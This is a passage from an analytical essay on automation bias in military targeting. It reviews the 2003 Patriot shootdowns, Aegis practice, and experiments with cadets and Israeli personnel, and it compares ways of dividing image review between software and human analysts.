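In the first row, the machine makes many mistakes, but an alert analyst catches 80 of them. If the developers reduce the mistakes to 30 and the analyst relaxes, slightly more get through. If they reduce them to 10, fewer get through, even though the analyst is just as relaxed. A much better machine is therefore safer overall in familiar conditions, although the analyst catches only two mistakes per thousand instead of 80.

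The last row is the most worrying. The machine has moved somewhere new and makes 100 mistakes again, but the analyst still has the habits formed when it made 10. Four times as many errors get through as in the first row, even though the machine's error rate is the same. People may notice the change and become more careful, as soldiers using Maven noticed when the weather affected an algorithm. How quickly they do so depends on whether anyone tells them about the mistakes they have already approved.

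### Whether complacency is a fault

Some researchers dislike the word "complacency" because it implies that the operator was lazy or smug. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have checked the machine, and then show that the operator checked it less often than that.

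Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a related complaint in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), that "complacency" often just renames the failure. An investigator says that a crew missed a signal because they were complacent, but the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed it.

These objections work well against many accident reports but less well against the experiments. In the 1993 study, people with the same tasks caught far more failures when the routine's reliability varied, so better monitoring was clearly possible. Moray could reply that a routine with varying reliability deserves closer watching than a steady one. That defence is reasonable for the people whose routine caught 88% of malfunctions, but hardly for those whose routine missed nearly half.

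Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" for a more practical reason. It suggests that the solution is to train people or change their procedures, but this doesn't address some of the causes. With software that flags suspicious objects, for example, the absence of a flag is evidence that an image contains nothing important. An analyst who looks less closely at unflagged images is using that evidence sensibly but will still miss some targets. Telling the analyst to be more vigilant would do little to change this.

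Paying less attention to the machine can probably be sensible for the analyst and still dangerous for the people near the target. The analyst deals with the effects of slow work every day but may never hear about a wrong strike. If so, "complacency" fairly describes the reduced checking but doesn't explain it well.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The inquiries that followed produced the most detailed public evidence about operators who trust an automated weapon. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft.

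Patriot crews don't see the objects they fire at. Computers classify each object the radar tracks, and the control station shows the results as icons on a screen, MIT Technology Review explains. The system also queries the transponders of friendly aircraft, using IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began tracking it. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

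The computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile for two main reasons. Its criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The aircraft's IFF also had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew didn't know about.

The crew had few ways to check the computer. Their battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as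 its flight path changed. But waiting would have been very dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also found that the crew had fired in line with existing procedures, and that the failed IFF led the system to misidentify the aircraft. The shootdown involved a mixture of trust in the machine, obedience to a procedure, shortage of time and lack of information, although writers on automation bias often cite it as a textbook case. An unusually sceptical crew might have held fire, but doing so would have gone against its training.

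Isolation is a weaker explanation for the second shootdown, in April. The Patriot system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot was killed. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. If all three were relying on Patriot's classification, their agreement was little extra evidence that it was correct.

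Both cases also show the effect of a low base rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which suggests that Patriot almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. Yet for a crew about to fire, the record of the war implies a nearly one in five chance that the target was friendly. The comparison is rough, because many flights never came near a battery and nobody knows how many wrong classifications crews rejected. It still shows that a system can seem almost perfect to the people who trained on it and be quite unreliable when they are about to fire.

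The Board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Operators' trust also had benefits. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces.

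Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, traced the problem beyond the crews to Patriot's developers and the Army. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. Developers didn't fully fix this and training didn't cover it, so crews could go on believing that the system wouldn't confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills", and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The operators' job had gradually changed from controlling the system to supervising it, but the Army hadn't changed its training or staffing to match.

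Hawley blames automation bias for the shootdowns but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they had largely done what the Army taught them. This seems right, because operators can hardly know how much to trust a machine if the people who know its weaknesses don't tell them.

According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's training choices caused this, not just automation. But automation may have hidden the loss, because the system kept classifying aircraft whether or not the officers still could.

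Ding (2024) mainly blames the software instead. Ding accepts that human error played some part, but argues that a better organisational culture in the Army couldn't have prevented the malfunction, which came from a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors while they were developing Patriot. This explanation fits the overly broad missile criteria well, and Hawley also criticises the developers. But the crew had learned to fire early, and the British found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which suggests that culture mattered too.

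### The Navy's Aegis practice

Aegis, the Navy system that USS Vincennes carried, is a useful comparison because it can do much the same things as Patriot. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, both systems have modes in which they can leave identification to the operator, identify objects automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire on their own while a person can still stop them.

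The two services used these options differently. In 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong identification. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the IFF equipment might well be faulty. A Patriot crew with the same warning might have interpreted the Tornado's lack of an IFF reply differently, although the Navy also told sailors to assume that an aircraft that gave no correct reply was hostile if time was short.

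Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training and rules can affect how much its people trust a machine. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't show that the Navy's approach leads to fewer mistakes. Patriot was in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, which allow less time for discussion than most aircraft approaching a ship, and there are no comparable error rates for the two systems. The Vincennes crew had the Navy's training and still misread correct data.

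Aegis crews can have the same difficulties as the Patriot crews did. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators found the data link that shares aircraft positions between ships had been dropping in and out for days, and the crew's IFF displays were sometimes out of date or missing. Relying on human judgement offers limited protection if the people judging have bad information. Bad information also contributed to the earlier attack on the Tornado, by a service that tended to rely on the machine instead.

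## What experiments with military personnel found

The Patriot and Aegis cases show how a few crews behaved in emergencies, and most laboratory research on automation bias has used students or doctors. Several newer experiments used cadets and serving soldiers, so they are better evidence on the third premise, that the person notices when the machine is wrong and acts on it. These participants generally deferred to the machine less than critics of military AI would have predicted, but it is less clear whether they used its advice well.

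### Algorithm aversion and confidence in one's own answer

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice despite knowing it is at least as good as the alternative. An analyst would show it if they knew the software was better than they were at recognising launchers, but went with their own guess whenever it differed from the software's answer.

To find algorithm aversion, an experiment has to show that people refuse good advice, and do so more often when it comes from a machine than from a person. Many refusals don't meet this test. An analyst who sees trays of bread in a truck and rejects the label "rocket launcher" is right. An analyst who is wrong but very sure might have rejected a colleague's advice just as firmly, in which case the problem is overconfidence rather than distrust of machines.

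In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. But according to the official inquiry, Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had no identification to reject. The inquiry found that they misread or misreported correct data.

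### Identifying aircraft: nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

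After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers attributed it to either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and said the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. They randomly made about half of the recommendations wrong, whichever description they used.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was described as well trained, they did so most often for a human, but when it was described as still in training, they did so more often for an AI. Perhaps people expect a partly trained AI to perform better than a partly trained human analyst.

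Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people's responses to AI advice varied with how much they already knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index, and estimated that people at the bottom of it changed their answers 20% of the time after AI advice, people in the middle up to 25%, and people at the top 16%. They interpret this as mild aversion among those who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and sensible reliance among those who know a lot.

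The curve may be real, but the data don't justify the labels. People at the top of the index changed their answers less often than people at the bottom, so it is odd to call the top group well calibrated and the bottom group averse. Justifying those labels would require knowing how often each group changed right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones, which can't be determined from the rate of switching. There are also very few people at the top of the index, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

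Self-confidence also had a small effect. Each extra practice round a participant got right reduced switching after AI advice by about one percentage point. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so most had little reason to insist on their own answers.

The West Point experiment is a reason to doubt that the military staff who identify aircraft would do it the same way as the general public. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a suitable group to study because nothing suggested a difference. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets, who volunteered from a compulsory course for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

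The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also followed wrong AI advice less often. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide to its wings and tail, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. Those totals include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

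This is good news for the teaming argument, and the difference is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may have helped, but say they can't prove it. Their analysis offers slight evidence against the AI part of this explanation, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for who was a cadet. The gap could also come from differences in who becomes a cadet, from military training in general, or from cadets taking the task more seriously. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, which further weakens the comparison.

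The adviser's supposed training affected the cadets' answers much more than whether it was a human or an AI. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, compared with 6.5% for AI advice and 6.1% for human advice. The paper gives the overall rate as 6.5% in its text but 14% in a table, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the rates themselves. These differences suggest that cadets who ignored the AI would mostly have ignored a person too.

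### What the 44% "aversion" figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets showed algorithm aversion in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. The cadets' rate almost certainly doesn't mean that future officers reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

The paper describes the analysis as limited to easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported totals for both cadets and civilians seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have included AI advice. The advice was right half the time at random, so it should have contradicted the cadets in about 262 of those trials, however good they were at the task. The reported total is 516. For civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560 trials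 with AI advice, and the reported total is 1,592.

If so, about half of each total should be trials with wrong advice. Twenty cadets' answers out of 258 is 7.8%, and 143 civilians' answers out of 796 is 18.0%. These match the adjusted estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% closely, which supports the reconstruction. The counts would then break down roughly as follows:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
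| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Wrong advice (about half)** | 258 | 796 |
| Changed their answer to follow it | 20 | 143 |
| **Correct advice (about half)** | 258 | 796 |
| Changed their answer to follow it | 29 | 78 |
| Did not change their answer ("aversion") | 229 | 718 |

The bottom row combines cadets who rejected correct advice with cadets who already agreed with it, because the researchers defined following advice as changing one's answer to match it. A cadet who first said "enemy", then heard the AI correctly say "enemy" and kept that answer would count as averse. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds. If they did as well in these rounds, they already agreed with the correct advice in about 199 of the 258 cases where the AI gave it. Only about 30 of the 229 "averse" cases would then be real refusals, which is about 6% of all trials with AI advice rather than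 44%.

Cadets still often turned down advice that would have helped them. The 30 refusals are about half of the 59 cases in which a cadet was wrong and the AI was right. If cadets were less accurate under time pressure, say 65%, the refusals would rise to about 61 out of 90. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, but cadets responded almost identically to human advice, which suggests confidence.

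The same problem affects the trials with wrong advice. The paper counts every unchanged answer in these trials as a correct rejection, even though some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI. In a real targeting cell, a second opinion would fail to catch these shared errors.

On these rough figures, the cadets kept about nine in ten of their correct answers when the AI was wrong (an s of 0.9) and took its advice in about half of the cases where they needed it (a q of 0.5). Both rates are higher than the averages of 0.80 and 0.34 in the decisions that Berger and colleagues examined. Although the AI's advice was no better than a coin toss, the cadets changed 29 answers from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong. The civilians corrected 78 answers and spoiled 143, so the advice made them worse. Their loss is a more reliable result than the cadets' small gain, which could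 easily be luck and would vanish if the split between right and wrong advice was a little uneven.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military experiment comes closer to the decision that matters, whether to approve a strike. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Some participants saw target intelligence from the system and others from human analysts. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a description of the project written before it had results, left open whether participants would trust the system or the analysts more.

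*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that military personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from an intelligence officer than when it came from an AI system, particularly when the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on the blog post *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), which reproduces the abstract, the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario.

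The participants may have objected less to machines than to unexplained recommendations. A soldier may assume that an intelligence officer has reasons and could give them if asked, but would not assume the same of a program that prints a name and a score without showing its sources.

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical writers have repeated the claim that people will rubber-stamp AI targets so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. The complaint is fair, because two thousand military personnel who could have deferred to the machine were warier of it than of their colleagues. Shereshevsky also warns that the finding comes from a single study with clear limitations.

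The most important limitation is that approval rates don't measure accuracy. If 100 recommendations include 20 bad ones, a fall in approvals from 80 to 70 could mean ten fewer bad strikes, ten fewer good ones or any mixture of the two. For the same reason, closing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement. Source details help a soldier spot a weak recommendation, but they can also make a wrong one look better supported, as the translated text message does in Airwars' invented case.

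Comparing responses to AI with responses to human analysts can also miss automation bias. Suppose the software is right half the time and the intelligence officer is right 90% of the time. A soldier who approves 70% of the software's targets and 80% of the officer's is relying on the software far too much, but the comparison would suggest algorithm aversion. The experiment shows that participants didn't favour the machine over a person, but not whether they relied on it more than its accuracy justified.

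### Australian cadets and labelled video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues scored decisions as right or wrong, so their experiment is more useful for judging accuracy. In August and September 2024, they tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainee could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

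In one series of clips, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, the stranger was a man or a woman with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and labels imitating those of Athena AI, a commercial recognition system. Some of these were wrong.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on the quality of the cadets' decisions, whether the labels were correct or wrong. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it, and that this assumption may be wrong.

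What the person carried mattered a great deal, and this part of the results is more disturbing than the part about labels. The paper reports coefficients from a choice model. If it is an ordinary logit model, as is usual for this kind of analysis, the chance of a correct decision is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the model's baseline plus the effects of what appears in the clip. For the clearer footage of the rifle and the camera, the baseline is 0.84, and the object adds 1.72 if it is a rifle and subtracts 1.72 if it is a camera. So x is 2.56 for the rifle, or about 93% correct decisions, and −0.88 for the camera, or about 29%. A wrong decision about a person with a camera meant shooting them, so on this calculation the cadets shot about seven in ten of them. Because the cadets relied on their own view of the footage and were often wrong, a correct label should have been very useful.

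In the series with the gun and the phone, the same calculation for the clearer footage gives about 96% and 94% correct. Labels could hardly have improved on that, although wrong ones could still have made accuracy worse.

The study is too small to establish that labels have no effect. For the clearer footage in the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.41 either way. If half the cadets would get a clip right without labels, that margin allows for anywhere from 40% to 60% getting it right with correct labels. A change of ten percentage points in whether soldiers shoot the right people would matter to an army. The model also estimates one average effect of labels for each series and resolution, so it could miss an effect limited to the clips with a camera.

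The instructions probably mattered as well. The researchers told participants that labels might be wrong, and half the labels in the set of clips were, so it was sensible to ignore them. Dobos and colleagues accept that the warning may explain part of the result, but suspect that people also prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar system. Both explanations seem plausible, and repeating the experiment with accurate labels and no warning could help separate them.

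### What officers say about trusting AI

Other studies ask military personnel about their attitudes instead of giving them a task. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI that helps with strategic decisions. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of a described system to measure how much each one affects people's answers. Officers trusted AI more if it had non-lethal uses, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

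Lushenko treats these thoughtful answers as evidence that soldiers do not defer to machines uncritically. The evidence is weak, because an officer can say that control and oversight matter and still approve a list of targets without reading it. Lushenko also notes that soldiers may adopt the attitudes to AI that their leaders expect.

Trust may depend on who is in danger and on familiarity with the equipment. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in 2017 that troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in particular disputed the finding.

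### Why the results differ

The four experiments asked people to do quite different things:

| | Participants | Decision | What they could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Friendly or enemy aircraft, before and after advice | A partly hidden aircraft | Changed answers in 23% of rounds |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | The same | The same | Followed about 8% of wrong AI advice in easier rounds |
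| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Whether to approve a strike | Source details, for some participants | Approved fewer AI strikes, unless they saw details |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Whether to shoot | Video of the person | No significant effect of labels |

Whether people could see the evidence probably explains much of this. The Australian cadets watched the stranger themselves and ignored the labels. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and mostly kept their own answers. The Israeli participants who received no source details had little to judge by except whether a person or a program was recommending the strike, and they were more cautious when it was a program. In all three cases people relied less on the machine than on their own eyes or a human colleague, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing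 but the machine to rely on.

The order of events matters too. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before hearing the advice, unlike the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study or most analysts who review flagged vehicles.

The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than most armies would accept, which gave people many chances to notice a problem. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015, in work that Dobos and colleagues cite, that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The classic experiments on complacency suggest that people may instead trust a system too much when it performs steadily. The same analyst might distrust new software after an early mistake and stop checking it after six good months.

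High stakes could make people more cautious or more willing to fire. The Israeli participants grew warier of the machine when a strike would cause more collateral damage, which suggests that soldiers become more careful when more civilians are at risk. But refusing to fire can also cost lives, and Patriot operators shot down the Tornado, killing its crew, because they thought a missile was about to hit them. A soldier whose friends are under attack may approve a doubtful target that they would refuse in a survey. Feelings about the enemy may also matter, since the comment on Schneier's post that describes the Israeli experiments lists a desire for revenge among the traits that went with approving more strikes.

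These differences make it easier to reconcile the experiments with field reports, such as press accounts of Israeli officers approving targets from a system called Lavender within seconds. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew that researchers were watching. That is possible, but it may also be that the officers in Gaza didn't especially trust the software and were short of time or following orders about how much checking to do. An experiment on individual judgement can't rule this out, because it doesn't include the commander who sets the rules.

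### Conditions that none of the experiments reproduced

The experiments were all shorter than a work shift. Participants judged ten aircraft or 12 short clips, or read scenarios in a survey, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. The experiments therefore could not show how carefully analysts check recommendations after weeks in which nearly all of them seem correct. Researchers who study complacency worry most about this situation.

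Participants also had no other tasks, unlike staff in a targeting cell or the people in the classic experiments who missed many failures. The aircraft task had short time limits, but each applied to a single picture, with no queue of further targets.

Participants also faced no real consequences. Their mistakes killed no one, and they had no superior waiting for more targets or friendly unit under fire. They made decisions alone, whereas real targeting decisions usually pass through several people.

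The experiments leave open how often military analysts miss a target because the software didn't flag it. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not detect such omission errors. Every aircraft was already on the screen, and every stranger walked into view.

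## Arrangements and training that keep the human check effective

The teaming argument's fourth premise is that an army can give each part of the work to people or machines, whichever do it better. An army can try to do this in several ways, and each leaves different mistakes uncaught. For example, how the army arranges the work determines whether an analyst sees a target that the software missed.

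### Five ways to share one stream of images

Take the earlier invented stream of 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are real targets. The software finds 18 of them and raises 49 false alarms. Suppose that an analyst working alone would wrongly flag 10% of the harmless vehicles and miss 15% of the targets. An army could combine the two in at least five ways:

| Arrangement | What people do | Mistakes they can catch | Mistakes that stay hidden |
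|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Judge the 67 images the software flags | False alarms | Targets the software passed over |
| Approval | Accept or refuse 67 recommended strikes | False alarms, if they look before agreeing | Targets the software passed over, and false alarms that look right at a glance |
| Comparison | Judge all 1,000 images without seeing the software's answers | Any mistake that only one of the two makes | Mistakes that both make |
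| Hand-over | Judge the images the software is unsure about | Both kinds, among uncertain cases | Both kinds, among confident cases |
| Veto | Watch the software act, and stop it if necessary | False alarms they notice in time | Targets the software passed over, and anything too fast to check |

One weapon can offer several of these arrangements. Kahn and colleagues, comparing Aegis and Patriot, describe an Aegis setting called Drop-Track, which filters from the display any radar tracks that match preset criteria for clutter such as weather. Aegis can also work by approval or veto. A crew that changes the setting also changes which mistakes it can catch.

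Filters are popular because they save so much work. If the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, an analyst who sees only what the software flags looks at 67 images, lets about five false alarms through and finds 15 of the 20 targets. Under comparison, the analyst looks at all 1,000 images and disagrees with the software about roughly 142, which someone else must settle. If that person gets them all right, the army finds nearly all 20 targets, with the same five false alarms. Each extra target takes about 240 additional looks. That could be reasonable for a navy searching for missiles, but few armies would do that much work to find trucks.

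Comparing human and machine answers also works only if nobody treats agreement as proof. In the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, teams gave an answer before seeing those of two AI teammates. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time. Disagreements should therefore go to someone who has not yet committed to an answer.

Approval resembles filtering, except that the analyst sees the machine's verdict along with the image. If that makes the analyst catch only one wrong recommendation in five, 39 of the 49 false alarms get through instead of five. The screen's design can make this worse. Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* that approval becomes the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

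A veto requires the most human attention. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Kahn and colleagues report that the driver, who was supposed to be supervising, had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Even attentive people may intervene late. On some questions in the trivia tournaments, AI teammates could answer without permission until their team muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment. A veto used this way works like Scharre's circuit breaker, which can stop a run of mistakes only after it has begun.

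### The filter's blind spot and the triage trap

An analyst who sees only what a filter passes on can be careful and sceptical and still never see the two targets it missed. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term "triage trap" for a broader version of this problem, in which software determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any of them.

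Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software presents one target, and the alternatives, including not striking at all, never appear. Telling the commander to be more sceptical helps with automation bias but doesn't reveal the missing options. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty. For the bakery's truck, the display might have to include "delivery truck" as the second most likely label.

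Talbert's main example comes from a training exercise. An AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit with their head down and in a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's feed a lower priority than others. When a different sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised them by their uneven walk. One anecdote can't show how common the trap is, as Talbert accepts, but it suggests a remedy. The analyst caught the mistake because someone had kept the footage and another source gave them a reason to review it.

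No commander could examine every image, however, so some filtering is always necessary. Human staff also decide what a commander sees. Commanders should still have a filter, but the triage trap is a reason to check what it discards.

Randomly checking the images that the software discards is a good way to measure the filter, though it rescues few of the day's missed targets. In the invented stream, the software discards 933 images, two of which show real targets. If an analyst reviews 100 of the discarded images at random, there is only about a one in five chance that the sample includes at least one target. After 30 such days, the analyst would have seen about six missed targets, enough for a rough estimate of how many the filter loses. Reviewing the images that fell just short of the threshold would find more for the same effort, but it would overlook a well-disguised launcher that the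 software confidently classified as harmless.

### Handing over uncertain cases

A hand-over rule lets the software decide the cases that are easy for it and gives the rest to people. The rule requires a confidence score for each image and thresholds that depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose an army treats a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss, and an analyst's time on one image as a twentieth as bad as a miss. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a real target, and suppose that the analyst has the error rates given above. The expected costs are then:

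- **The software dismisses the vehicle:** p
- **The software approves it:** 10(1 − p)
- **The analyst decides:** 0.15p + (1 − p) + 0.05

The rule picks whichever is lowest:

| Probability of a real target | Software dismisses | Software approves | Analyst decides | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 7.00 | 0.80 | Dismiss |
| 70% | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.46 | Hand over |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.21 | Approve |

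With errors weighted this way, the software should hand over every vehicle between about 57% and 98%. For a ship under missile attack, a miss might be ten times as bad as a false alarm. The software would then hand over only cases between about 2% and 35%, and fire on anything above 35%. Whoever sets these thresholds is judging how many launchers should be allowed to escape to avoid hitting one family's car.

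If an army requires a person to approve every strike, the software can decide easy cases only by dismissing them. The hand-over rule then works as a filter and has the same blind spot, because people don't review the cases the software dismisses.

The best evidence for handing cases over to people is the small gain in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. They ran their AI 50 times on each statement and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as its confidence. People took over when this was 62% or less. On those 280 statements, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and groups of people 71.3%, so people added about 30 correct answers. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on these same statements, which inflates the result a little, but a range of other thresholds also worked.

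The rule's main weakness is that it leaves the AI's confident mistakes unreviewed. By the study's figures, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on statements where its confidence was above the threshold. Running a model repeatedly measures how consistent it is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will seem certain. In one of the trivia games, an AI teammate interrupted a question after a few words about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

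A move to new terrain can make confident mistakes much more common. In the earlier example of software calibrated at the front and then moved to a town, a score of 98% would mean a real probability of only about 50%. Roughly half the vehicles just above the threshold would be civilian, yet the rule would let the software approve them without handing any over to a person, because its scores would class them as easy. The army would have to recalibrate the scores with labelled local images before using the rule in the town.

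### Judging before seeing the advice

One measure meant to improve the check itself, whichever arrangement an army uses, is to make analysts record their own answer before they see the software's. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, summarise earlier research in which making advice harder to accept in this way reduced over-reliance but took people more effort. The order in which people see information also matters outside the usual laboratory tasks. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when they saw them before the reviews, and that people who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion.

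That resistance is useful when the software is wrong but harmful when it is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, but only 36% when they had been most confident. Judging first probably raises s, the chance of keeping a correct answer, but lowers q, the chance of accepting a needed correction. The doctors who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's showed the same pattern.

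An army could limit the harm by letting the analyst's first judgement delay a strike but not clear one. If the analyst's first answer is "not a target", the strike would wait until someone resolved the disagreement with the software. If it is "target", the analyst couldn't use that answer to overrule the software when it rates the identification as uncertain. This would protect civilians, but the army would miss more real targets.

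Talbert proposes a weaker version, in which the analyst sees the recommendation immediately but sees the confidence score only after recording a judgement. This would stop the score from influencing that judgement, but the analyst would still know the software's recommendation before forming a view. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, a label alone misled many of the radiologists.

### Showing evidence, confidence and explanations

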